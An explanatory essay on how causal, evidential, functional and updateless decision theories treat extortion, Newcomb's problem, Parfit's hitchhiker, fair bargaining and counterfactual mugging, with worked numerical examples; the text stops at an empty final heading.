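# Extortion, mugging and inflated claims of loss in decision theory

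## Debts, threats and the decision theories that judge them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. It includes the study of demands, which are requests for payment based on a loss that has happened, could happen or would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a homeowner returns from a long trip to find that a roofer has mended a hole in her roof without asking. He wants $500 and says he will remove the new tiles if she doesn't pay. He calls the money a debt because the rain would have done $2,000 of damage and any sensible owner would have hired him. She calls it extortion because she never agreed to anything and he is threatening her house. Should she pay, and does the answer depend on what she would have agreed to if he had phoned her before starting work?

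The leading decision theories disagree about whether that imaginary phone call should count for anything.

### Acts, policies and predictors

The theories share a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome:

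EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 70% chance that the roofer will strip the tiles and let the rain in if she refuses. Refusing then costs her 0.7 × $2,000 = $1,400 on average and paying costs her $500, so by this calculation she should pay.

But the sum takes the demand as given. Perhaps roofers mend roofs unasked only in streets where the owners are known to pay. Her readiness to pay would then be part of the reason he is at her door. To take account of that, she has to judge not just a single act but a policy, which is a rule that fixes in advance what she does in every situation she might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a policy as a map from observations to actions. It points out that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, because it can always adopt the policy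 of doing whatever looks best after each observation. An agent that picks its acts one at a time cannot always reproduce the best policy.

Both methods usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when there is a predictor, meaning a party who forecasts the agent's response and acts on the forecast. A roofer who has asked around about which owners pay is an ordinary example. One remedy is commitment, a binding decision, visible to others, to act in a set way whatever happens later. If the homeowner had signed a contract with her neighbours never to pay for unrequested work, and nailed a copy to the gate, the roofer would have had little reason to start. Nobody disputes that such commitments can be worth making, but there is disagreement about how an agent should act if she would have been glad to make one and didn't.

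### Four rules and Newcomb's problem

The theories disagree about what "if" means in the formula for expected utility. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss does not cause the result of the second. An act can likewise be evidence for something it does not cause, and the theories differ on whether to count such evidence when calculating the act's expected utility.

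Causal decision theory (CDT) leaves it out. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. It maximises E(U | do(a), x), where x is what the agent has observed and do(a) means setting the act by intervention, so that only the things the act causes change with it.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are, and so maximises the ordinary conditional expectation E(U | a, x).

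*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It chooses the action a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(x) = a)), where FDT(x) is the procedure's output given the observation x.

Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though the name came later. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation, including the observation that a demand has arrived. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes the expected utility of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where E runs over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f. The agent finds the best f once, then looks up what f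 prescribes for whatever it sees.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts the million in the opaque box only if she predicts that the agent will take that box alone.

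A CDT agent reasons that the million is either there, with probability p, or not. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the contents. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one.

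An FDT agent reaches the same two figures by different reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that such a good predictor must have something like a working model of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure returns "one box", the model very probably did too, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. This doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. The UDT agent also takes one box, because one-boxing was the better policy before the predictor filled any box.

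*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that any predictor who does better than blind guessing will lead an EDT agent to take one box if the prize is large enough. With these prizes, the predictor needs an accuracy just above 50.05%, far below 99%. The paper also considers an agent who takes both boxes with probability p, and writes q(p) for the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. The agent's average winnings are then $1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p)). If q always rises less than a thousandth as fast as p, the agent does best by always taking both boxes. If it always rises faster than that, the agent does best by always taking one. This sensitivity of the forecast to the agent's disposition also matters in extortion, where the forecast is about whether a victim will give in.

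Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. They usually answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They allow that a rational person might cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, but hold that the act itself still gives up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the act she expects, regardless of how the agent arrives at it, so a rational agent can predictably one-box.

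The argument is still going on. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) starts with a case where CDT's advice is uncontroversial: a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so giving up smoking would not help. The paper then changes the case in small steps towards Newcomb's problem. Its challenge to opponents of CDT is to name the step at which causal reasoning goes wrong. It also raises a difficulty for FDT, since an FDT agent should perhaps take both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories without modelling anyone's reasoning. Extorters are often like this predictor. They may know only that firms of a certain size tend to pay, without having a copy of any firm's decision procedure.

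### What the agent does with what it sees

Newcomb's problem in its usual form separates CDT from the other three theories. A version in which both boxes are transparent separates EDT from FDT and UDT. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that the second box contains a million dollars.

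Here the EDT agent, like the CDT agent, takes both boxes. It can already see the million, so its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there, and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. But the predictor can foresee that both agents will do this. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) put such agents' average earnings at about $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent that could commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there. FDT and UDT agents leave the $1,000 in that case without committing beforehand.

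The target of a demand sees it after the other party has acted, much as an agent sees the full box. CDT and EDT agents update on the demand, so they discard every possibility in which no demand came and choose the best act given the possibilities that remain. A UDT agent still includes the discarded possibilities when it calculates expected utility. Dai's first worked example was counterfactual mugging, in which an agent is asked for money because a coin toss went against it. Vladimir Nesov had posed the problem five months earlier, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

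FDT as published, like UDT, does not update on what the agent sees. An FDT agent uses its observation only to identify which output it is choosing, such as what its procedure returns on seeing a full box. It then weighs that output across all the cases, including those in which the box turns out empty. MacDermott and colleagues therefore class FDT as an updateless theory, but they warn that it is hard to compare with UDT because it lacks a full formal definition. An older relative, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, does update on what the agent sees, as contributors to the online discussion *Let's discuss functional decision theory* explain.

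FDT and UDT still differ in how much the agent chooses at once, since the published FDT formula selects an act for the current observation and the later form of UDT selects a whole policy. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives a case where this matters. Someone copies an agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, tells each its role, and has them play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives the guard 4 and the inmate 3, and mutual defection gives them 0 and −1. An agent that picks a policy before learning its role expects 3.5 from cooperating in both roles and −0.5 from defecting in both, so it cooperates. A guard using the published FDT formula chooses only its output for "I am the guard", treats the inmate's output as separate, and defects. The inmate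 defects for the same reason.

The flaw is easy to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies, and that version cooperates. Dai's original formula had the same flaw, and Dai corrected it in 2010. The remaining disagreement between the two camps is about how an agent should imagine its own procedure giving an answer that it does not give. FDT relies on a graph of logical dependencies, similar to a causal graph. Dai would rather get the result from ordinary conditional probabilities, applied to uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody yet has a general method for drawing the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

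The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more basic complaint. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that someone who sees two full boxes should rationally take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one ends up a millionaire. Schwarz attributes the one-boxers' success to the set-up, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as the measure of rationality. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests easing the dispute by treating the motive for leaving the $1,000 as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. On that reading, the homeowner who pays because she would have agreed by phone is keeping a promise she never had the chance to make. The mathematics does not settle whether such a promise can create an obligation.

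### Armstrong's model of extortion

The homeowner cannot yet tell from this whether the roofer is a creditor or an extorter. In ordinary English, blackmail is extortion by threatening to reveal information, but decision theorists often use the word for extortion in general. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a model of the general case.

The extorter moves first and either makes a threat or makes none, which leaves both parties at the default. If he makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If she resists, he either carries out the threat or drops it. Armstrong's conditions concern how the two rank these outcomes. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, or he would have no reason to make a threat. For the threat to be a true one, surrender must leave the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either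 dropping it or never making it. For the threat to be extortion, carrying it out must also leave the victim worse off than the default.

Some invented figures, measured from the default, show the contrast between a protection racket and the sale of a used car.

| Ending | Shopkeeper | Racketeer | Car buyer | Car seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (no threat, no deal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrender (pay what the other side asks) | −100 | +100 | +200 | +300 |
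| Resist, and the other side carries out the threat | −1,000 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resist, and the other side backs down | 0 | 0 | +400 | +100 |

Every offer in a negotiation, including the car seller's, carries an implicit threat to walk away, and Armstrong does not think that threats alone make extortion. But if the seller walks away, the buyer is back where she started, whereas the shopkeeper loses her shop if the racketeer carries out his threat. She would much prefer that he could not make a believable threat. He gains nothing by burning the shop down once she has refused, so his income depends on her believing that he would do it anyway.

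Whether an act is extortion does not depend on whether its demand is fair. On some views of the default, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extorting fair treatment.

Every outcome in the model is measured from the default, which makes the model hard to apply, because the same sums of money can describe either bargaining or extortion. If the default is the roof with a hole in it, the homeowner stands to lose $2,000 to the rain. Paying the roofer leaves her $1,500 better off than that, and if he strips the tiles she is only back where she was, so he is bargaining, though belatedly. If the default is the sound roof she found on her return, paying leaves her $500 worse off and refusing may leave her $2,000 worse off, which is extortion.

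Armstrong's historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans thought the default was obviously a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and that the Soviet Union was recklessly departing from it. The Soviet government found it just as obvious that the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once American ships had blockaded the island and Soviet vessels were steaming towards them, nuclear war began to look like the default, and hardly any demand counts as extortion when the alternative is nuclear war.

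His other example is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures for a great deal of money, which looks like pure blackmail. If the couple merely wandered into a picture of somebody else, the photographer is doing them a favour by suppressing it, and charging for the favour. Suppose instead that he likes to work in places where trysts often happen. Or suppose he doesn't choose those places for the trysts, but photographers who work anywhere else cannot make a living, so only the ones near the trysting places are left.

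Philosophers who write about coercion have met the same difficulty. Nozick took as his baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that each of those adjectives can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating in return for some service, the proposal is an offer relative to what usually happens but a threat relative to what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer later argued for the moral baseline. Armstrong thinks that having some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it once they know what it is.

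One objection to Armstrong is that an account of extortion should start from how the other side's conduct depends on its beliefs about yours, rather than from norms. On this view, a demand is extortion if you are better off when others expect you to refuse, and trade if you are better off when they expect you to accept. The racketeer has no reason to visit a shopkeeper who he knows will never pay, so her reputation gets her 0 instead of −100. A buyer with a reputation for never buying gets 0 instead of +200. If one still wants a default, it is whatever would have happened if the demander had not believed that demands work.

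Defenders of the default can object, with some justification, that this only renames the old notion and that the new counterfactual may be no easier to evaluate. But the change turns Armstrong's puzzles about the photographer into the factual question of whether he would have been standing there if couples never paid. In the version where market pressure has driven out everyone else, no photographer intends any harm, but the couples' willingness to pay keeps photographers near the trysting places, so by this test it is still extortion. The roofer's case also depends on what he would have done if he had expected the homeowner to refuse. If he would have left the hole alone, she gains from being known to pay, but if he would have mended it anyway, out of kindness or for practice, she gains from being known to refuse.

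The test also bears on the disagreement between CDT and UDT. A CDT agent that has made no commitment treats the demander's belief as already fixed when the demand arrives, so that belief gives it no reason to refuse this time. A UDT agent treats the belief as something its policy can affect, most plainly when the demander has predicted its answer, as in mechanical blackmail.

People who would enjoy carrying out their threats are the hardest to classify. A man who likes blowing up cars, and who will take $10,000 to leave yours alone, does not meet Armstrong's condition that carrying out the threat must leave him worse off. His conduct also does not depend on what he expects you to do, since he would have blown up the car anyway. Paying him looks like an ordinary purchase, and a person who is about to be hit regardless may reasonably want the option of paying to be hit less hard. But if people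 treat him that way, other extorters have a motive to acquire his tastes, or pretend to have them, so that their threats will pass for offers. One then has to ask whether they would have acquired those tastes if they had expected everyone to refuse.

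## A rescuer who raises the price after the rescue

A person can also benefit from a forecast that they will pay. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert where only one other person is driving. He offers this stranger a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is transparent, meaning a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

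Decision theorists now use a harsher version called Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a traveller who is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to him. He cannot enforce the bargain, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If he leaves her there, she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

A CDT traveller who reaches the city reasons that nothing she does there can put her back in the desert, so she keeps the $1,000. An EDT traveller also keeps it because she can already see the outcome, just as an EDT agent takes both transparent boxes. Both can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

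Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* considers the reply, on behalf of CDT, that the traveller could simply keep a straight face, since CDT treats a facial expression as one more act with useful effects. But a driver who expected travellers to control their faces would no longer take their faces as evidence. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky supposes that the driver also asks the traveller whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in the city, and watches her face as she answers.

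For an FDT traveller, the output of her decision procedure on finding herself in the city determines both whether she pays and what she expects herself to do while the driver is studying her face. If the output were "refuse", she would have known that in the desert and died there, so she pays. A UDT traveller works out that the best policy includes paying on arrival, and arriving does not change that calculation. None of this requires the driver to think as she does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that two agents' actions will be correlated whenever one decides by examining how the other decides, even if their methods are quite different.

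Suppose the driver is wrong 1% of the time about payers and non-payers alike, and being left in the desert is worth $0. A traveller who will pay gains 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, and one who won't gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. As with Newcomb's predictor, an accuracy barely above 50% would make paying the better policy.

Parfit did not conclude that paying is rational. He considers the objection that he could decide to keep his promise, since doing so would be good for him, and answers that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Under the self-interest theory, he should become trustworthy if he can, but paying is still irrational when the time comes. To show that this is coherent, he describes a robber who orders him to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway, so that nobody can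 describe the robber's car to the police. Parfit swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit argues that it was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that CDT can favour being disposed to pay while recommending against paying, and they count this against CDT. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of choice would endorse, whereas according to CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. They also notice that many people who would pay the driver would take both transparent boxes in the last section's version of Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. One explanation they suggest is the moral one that a traveller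 who refuses to pay is betraying someone who saved her life.

### A larger bill in town

Acting out of gratitude differs from following FDT if the driver raises his price after the rescue. Suppose he agreed to $1,000 in the desert, but on reaching the city he asks for $5,000, saying that the detour damaged his axle and made him miss a delivery. A grateful traveller might well pay. A traveller who follows FDT or UDT first asks whether her readiness to pay the extra $4,000 influenced his decision to stop for her.

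He still has no way to make her pay, so this is not extortion. If the default is being left in the desert, she would be $995,000 better off than the default by Armstrong's measure. The $5,000 looks trivial in that comparison, but any demand below $1,000,000 would also leave her better off.

We assume for now that the trip really costs the driver less than $1,000 and that his forecast of whether he will be paid is right 99% of the time.

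| The traveller's policy | What the driver asks for in town | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | — | $10,000 |
| Pay only the agreed fare | any amount | $989,010 |
| Pay whatever he asks, up to the value of the rescue | $5,000 | $985,050 |
| Pay whatever he asks, up to the value of the rescue | $990,000 | $9,900 |

If the driver asks for $5,000, a traveller who pays whatever he asks does only slightly worse than one who holds to the agreed fare. But a driver who can foresee that she will pay has reason to ask for almost the whole value of the rescue. If he asks for $990,000, she does worse on average than someone who never pays at all. The agreed fare doesn't protect her, because both of them know he will raise it.

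According to Arbital, central banks have a similar problem. A central bank wants investors to believe that it won't rescue irresponsible firms. But when a large firm is about to fail, a bailout looks far more convenient than a collapse, and the bank has already had the benefits of seeming strict. Investors can foresee this, so they may ignore the bank's warnings from the start. In practice, a bank that gives in also damages its reputation for next time. The hitchhiker doesn't have to consider this, because the hitchhiker meets one driver once.

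Paying only the agreed fare does well in the table because the driver's costs are assumed to be low. Suppose instead that the trip will cost him $3,000 and he knows it. He foresees that she will never pay more than $1,000, so he expects to lose $2,000 by stopping, and he drives on. She loses $1,000,000 because she would have refused an overcharge of a few thousand dollars. The last section's test for telling trade from extortion gives opposite answers for the two drivers. If the driver's costs are low, she is better off when he expects her to refuse the extra money, but if they are high, she is better off when he expects her to pay it.

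### The best cap when costs are uncertain

Usually she won't know what kind of driver has stopped. She can still set a cap k, meaning that she will pay whatever he asks up to k and never more. A driver who foresees this will ask for k whatever his costs are, and he will make the trip only if his true cost is at most k. Write V for the value of the rescue and F(k) for the chance that his true cost is at most k. Her average gain, if his forecast of her policy is perfect, is

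G(k) = F(k) × (V − k).

A higher cap gets more drivers to stop but leaves her with less from each rescue. If F is smooth, the best cap satisfies F′(k) × (V − k) = F(k), where F′(k) is the rate at which the chance of rescue rises with the cap. When she raises the cap by a dollar, the left side is what she gains from the extra drivers, and the right side is what she loses by paying a dollar more to those who would have stopped anyway.

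Suppose drivers' costs average $1,000 and have a long tail, with F(k) = 1 − e^(−k/1000). About 37% of drivers then have costs above $1,000, and about one in 150 has costs above $5,000.

| Cap | Chance that the driver stops | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 63.2% | $631,500 |
| $5,000 | 99.3% | $988,300 |
| $6,900 | 99.9% | $992,100 |
| $50,000 | almost 100% | $950,000 |
| $999,000 | almost 100% | $1,000 |

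The best cap is about $6,900. With these costs she should pay the $5,000, even though the driver may be lying about his axle, because a policy of refusing would have deterred too many honest people. If he asked for $50,000, she should give him only $6,900. If she had known that no driver's costs exceeded $1,000, the best cap would have been $1,000 or less, since a higher one would not have helped her.

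The best cap depends much more on the drivers' costs than on the value of her life. In this example, raising the value of the rescue from $1,000,000 to $10,000,000 raises the best cap only to about $9,200. If she is merely late for something and the rescue is worth only $2,000, the best cap falls to about $790. That is less than the average cost of the trip, and she should accept that nearly half of the drivers will leave her there.

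The calculation doesn't depend on the driver naming his price in town. A driver who knows that the trip will cost him $3,000 can say so in the desert. The traveller could therefore agree to any fare up to $6,900 before she gets in, and refuse to pay more afterwards. This policy attracts the same drivers as a cap that applies in town, and it removes the incentive to quote low and raise the price later. A driver who can't tell in advance what the trip will cost can quote more to cover the risk. So refusing to pay more than the agreed fare is a good policy as long as she is willing to agree to a high enough fare. The $5,000 demand is a hard case only for a traveller who has not made it clear that she will agree to more than $1,000 in the desert.

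Maritime law relies less on the agreed price. Under Article 7 of the International Convention on Salvage (1989), which British legislation reproduces as the *Text of Convention*, a rescue contract can be annulled or modified if it was made under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the services actually rendered. A captain who promised a fortune while the ship was sinking can therefore seek a reduction, and a salvor whose job turned out much harder than the price implied can seek an increase. This requires someone who can investigate what the rescue really cost, whereas the traveller has only the driver's word for it.

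### Disagreement before the deal

The cap calculation assumes that the traveller sets the terms. But the driver could equally well have a policy of leaving anyone who won't pay $900,000, and then the traveller would die if she kept to her cap of $6,900. If each side's policy depends on what it expects of the other, neither can simply work out its best reply. One approach is for each to start from a price it considers fair and decide how to treat people who disagree about that price.

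Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, addresses this problem. It starts with two players who play the prisoner's dilemma four times and can predict each other's strategies. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives each of them 12, and defecting throughout gives each of them 8. Suppose the first player insists on defecting in one round while the second cooperates in all four, so that the first gets 14 and the second gets 9. The second player would gain by accepting, since 9 is more than 8. But if she would accept, anyone who could predict that would offer her nothing better, so Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse.

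Now suppose the first player sincerely believes that a fair result is 13 for himself and 11 for her. She shouldn't accept that either, because it would reward people for adopting ideas of fairness that favour them. She can, however, accept a deal that gives him 11 and her 10. Both do better than 8, and he gets less than the 12 he would have had under the deal she considers fair. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than under the fair one. A player can prepare a descending list of acceptable deals, such as 100 each, then 98 for herself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and stop when the terms become too lopsided.

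The list works only if there are suitable deals to put on it, and often the only choice is to accept or refuse. Refusing at random solves this, because a deal that may fall through is worth less to both sides. The 2013 proposal did not include random refusal, as Samin notes in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). Random refusal appears in Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, which concerns an experiment where one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing.

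In that game, CDT and EDT responders accept $1, because the alternative by the time the offer arrives is nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who accepted only offers of $5 or more would avoid that, but two people who disagreed slightly, one thinking $5 fair and the other $4.99, could end up with nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that the responder should always accept a fair offer and accept an unfair one with a probability that falls as the proposer demands more. If $5 of the $10 is fair and the proposer demands d dollars, where d is more than 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/d, such as Yudkowsky's example of (5/d)^1.01.

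Suppose the proposer demands 6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects just under 6 × 5/6 = 5. An equal split would have given him 5 for certain. If he demands any larger amount d, the responder accepts with probability less than 5/d, so he still expects less than 5.

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average lost to failed deals |
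|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

This protection makes about one deal in six fail when the proposer demands 6, although both people would have preferred a 6–4 split to nothing. Her refusals lower his average from 6 to 4.99 and hers from 4 to 3.33. If he would have demanded 6 regardless, perhaps because he honestly thinks it fair, she gains nothing by refusing.

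The rule is nevertheless about as forgiving as it can be without rewarding unfair demands. One reader of Samin's essay proposed accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. That also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice, but an offer of 4 would succeed only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under the original rule. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later wording by Yudkowsky, in which the responder is not trying to destroy the proposer's gains in retaliation, since the unfair offer "could be an honest mistake".

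In the discussion of the 2013 proposal, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side receives what the other thinks it deserves. If the responder thinks 5 each is fair and the proposer thinks it should be 6 for him and 4 for her, he gets 5, she gets 4, and they throw away 1. She does better than the 3.33 she would average under random refusal, and he does no worse. But they need a way to destroy part of his share without touching hers. Another participant objected that the proposer loses nothing by overclaiming, so a little malice or noise is enough to make him do it. The small penalty in Yudkowsky's rule gives him a reason not to overclaim. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

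The figure of 5/d assumes that the other side gets nothing if the deal fails and has no costs if it succeeds. Yudkowsky warns that the calculation must include any such fallback gain and costs. Let s be the other side's fair gain, d the gain it demands, b what it would get without a deal, and p the probability that the demand is accepted. The demand is unprofitable when p × d + (1 − p) × b < s, so p must be below (s − b)/(d − b). In an example from Arbital, a player who is entitled to 6 demands 7 and would get 3 if the talks failed. The acceptance probability must then be below 3/4, and Arbital suggests accepting 74% of the time, which gives him 5.96 on average.

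Following this formula in the desert could be very dangerous for the traveller. Suppose she thinks $1,000 is a fair price and knows that the trip costs the driver $400, so his fair profit is $600. If he demands $5,000, his profit would be $4,600. To make that demand less profitable on average than the fair price, she has to accept it with a probability below 600/4,600, or 13%. She would run an 87% risk of death over a $4,000 difference. A driver who foresaw this would have no reason to make the demand, but one who honestly thought $5,000 was fair would make it anyway. Graded refusal carries little risk when both sides expect to gain similar amounts and have similar ideas of fairness, but it can be disastrous when one side has far more at stake.

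The result reverses if fairness means splitting the gains from the rescue equally. The fair price is then $500,200, so she should accept $5,000 at once. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the fair split from anything more basic. The 2013 proposal openly assumes a "magical" solution to that problem, and according to the page on the Ultimatum Game, nobody has formally derived an answer for two players who both reason this way.

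In laboratory experiments, people refuse unfair offers more often than they would under Yudkowsky's rule. In one set of results he reports, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Proposers therefore earned $4.80 on average by offering $5 and $3.15 by offering $3. Some of the extra refusals may be sensible if a few people are too lenient. If most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, it earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but responders who accept it 90% of the time raise that to $6.30. Once more than one responder in 14 is this lenient, offering $3 earns more than $5 on average, and everyone else has to refuse more often to prevent it.

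Responders also seem to care whether the proposer had a choice. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), responders were much more willing to accept $2 when they knew the rules did not allow a higher offer. A policy of discouraging low offers would explain this, because refusing cannot discourage an offer the proposer was unable to improve. A simple dislike of unequal shares would not explain it. A traveller who could see that the driver's axle really was broken would have a similar reason to be lenient.

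Random refusal also goes wrong if the other side can ask again. A proposer could open by demanding 9, which the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9, and propose an equal split if she refuses. He would average about 7.2 and she about 2.8. Samin suggests turning down the opening demand, explaining the rule, and drawing lots only over the other side's final offer. A commenter replied that people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, such as an alternative falling through, and that the responder often can't tell this from a tactic. She loses some honest deals if she refuses to reopen talks, but if she always reopens them, the other side loses nothing by opening with a high demand.

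## A demand based on a coin toss that went the other way

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses a problem in which the demander, unlike the driver who saved the traveller's life in the desert, has done nothing for the agent and never will. A predictor known to be completely honest says that she has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so she is asking the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent had never heard of this game before the toss and will never meet her again.

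Despite the name, nobody is threatening anyone. If the agent refuses, the predictor goes away and the agent keeps its $100. By the first section's test the game is a trade, because an agent does better when she expects it to pay. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. But the agent that has to pay already knows that the coin landed tails.

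A CDT agent refuses because paying would only cost it $100. An EDT agent also refuses because it already knows the result, so paying would not be evidence of anything good. Before the toss, both would have signed a contract fining them $1,000 for refusing, and LessWrong's entry on the problem reports general agreement that an agent should commit in advance if it can. FDT and UDT agents pay without a contract, because being willing to pay on tails would have won them the prize on heads.

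An agent that compares policies will still refuse to pay if it takes tails as given, because paying then scores −$100 and refusing scores $0. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that, to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent has to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and also stop conditioning on its observations.

A CDT agent might still pay if it suspected that it was a simulation. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears the demand can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. If it thinks the two are equally likely, and the copy cares about the original's money, then paying causes an average gain of $4,950. A predictor who only studied the agent's character would not give it this reason to pay.

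She doesn't have to be a perfect predictor either. If she is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy when 5,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 50, so any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

One of Nesov's readers suggested a more everyday version. A lottery company comes to your street with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most of the readers who answered would pay him, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it. Bob resembles the roofer who mended the hole without asking, except that Bob's favour brought you nothing. But he is still your neighbour, and you may want to pay him so that he does such favours again. He might also have given you a winning ticket without considering whether you would have paid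 for a losing one, in which case your willingness to pay would have gained you nothing.

### A larger demand

Suppose the predictor asks for x dollars instead of $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5x dollars. This is $2,500 if she asks for $5,000, $50 if she asks for $9,900, and nothing if she asks for $10,000. A UDT agent whose utility is linear in money therefore pays any amount up to $10,000, but no more.

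Most people's utility is not linear over such sums. If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth W, it should pay at most $10,000 × W/(W + $10,000). With wealth of $20,000, its limit is about $6,700.

A UDT agent pays only the sum on which the prize depended. Suppose she would have paid out on heads to any agent willing to pay $100 on tails, and then, seeing tails, she asks for $5,000. Being willing to pay the extra $4,900 would have earned the agent nothing on heads, so it gives her $100 and refuses the rest. The traveller paid only the agreed fare for a similar reason, though she also had to worry about putting off drivers with high costs.

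Whatever the agent gains from this game on average, the predictor loses. If she asks for $100, she loses an average of $4,950 per game, and she breaks even only if she asks for $10,000. So nobody would run the game honestly for profit at a price worth accepting. Nesov answered this kind of suspicion by stipulating that the predictor isn't trying to win. Without that stipulation, a stranger who asks for $100 because of a coin toss is more likely to be a liar.

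### When the coin toss may be invented

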